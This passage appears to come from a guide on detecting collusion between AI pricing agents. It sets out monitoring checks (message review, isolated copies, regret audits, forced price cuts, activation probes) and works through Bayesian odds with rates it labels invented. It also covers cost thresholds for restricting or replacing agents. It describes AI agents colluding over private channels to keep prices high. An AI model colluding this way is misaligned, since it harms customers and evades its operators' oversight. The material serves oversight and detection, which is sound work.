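3. **Read the prompts, messages and shared files.** Look for an instruction to collude, a private channel or a plan.
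4. **Replace one agent with an isolated copy.** If the link to the copy is just as strong, the shared model or data probably explains it.
5. **Run a regret audit on each agent.** Take the costs from invoices and not from the agents.
6. **Force a price cut in a copy of the market.** See whether the other agent punishes it.
7. **Use an activation probe if the model's internal activity is available.** Test it first on agents that received an instruction to collude and refused.

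The operator can combine the results if it knows how often each check is positive for colluding and innocent pairs. The best way to find out is to plant coalitions in copies of the deployment. The following rates are invented:

| Check | Positive for colluding pairs | Positive for innocent flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Link is stronger than with an isolated copy | 80% | 20% |
| Regret is high with verified costs | 70% | 10% |
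| The rival punishes a forced price cut | 60% | 5% |

The starting odds of collusion are 1 to 9. A link stronger than the one with the isolated copy is four times as likely for a colluding pair as for a non-colluding pair, so it raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. High regret multiplies the odds by seven, which raises the probability to 76%. If agent 12 then punishes a forced cut by agent 7, the odds rise another twelvefold and the probability reaches 97%.

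If agent 12 does not punish the cut, the probability falls from 76% to 57%. It stays high because, at these rates, the forced cut misses 40% of colluding pairs. If the regret audit is negative but agent 12 punishes the cut, the probability is 64%, and the operator should check whether the cost figures are too high.

This multiplication assumes that the checks make mistakes independently. If the regret audit and the forced price cut rely on the same faulty estimate of demand, they may be wrong together. In the extreme case, the second positive result adds nothing and the probability stays at 76%. The operator would also need to test about 60 clean copies without a single false alarm to be reasonably confident that a check flags fewer than 5% of innocent pairs.

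Some conflicts suggest a particular explanation:

| Results | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Strong link, low regret | Ordinary competition, or overstated costs | Verify the costs |
| Strong link, high regret, no punishment | Poor pricing, a general tendency to cooperate, or collusion without punishment | Pair each agent with a different rival |
| Messages contain a plan, low regret | The agents did not carry out the plan | Close the channel and keep monitoring |
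| No link where competition should create one, high regret | Possibly a perfect cartel | Force a price change instead of a cost change |
| Only the activation probe is positive | The agent may have received an instruction and refused it | Find out who wrote the instruction |

The operator needs more certainty for responses that would cost more if the pair were innocent. Suppose another month of collusion would cost customers $8,000. A temporary restriction that would cost $2,000 if the pair were innocent is worthwhile once the probability of collusion exceeds 20%. Replacing both agents would cost $72,000 if they were innocent, so it is worthwhile only if the probability exceeds 90%.

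After the comparison with the isolated copy, the probability of a coalition is already 31%, so the operator could hide agent 12's past prices from agent 7. A similar restriction lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. The operator can run the remaining checks on the saved copies, and should replace the agents only if agent 12 also punishes the forced price cut.
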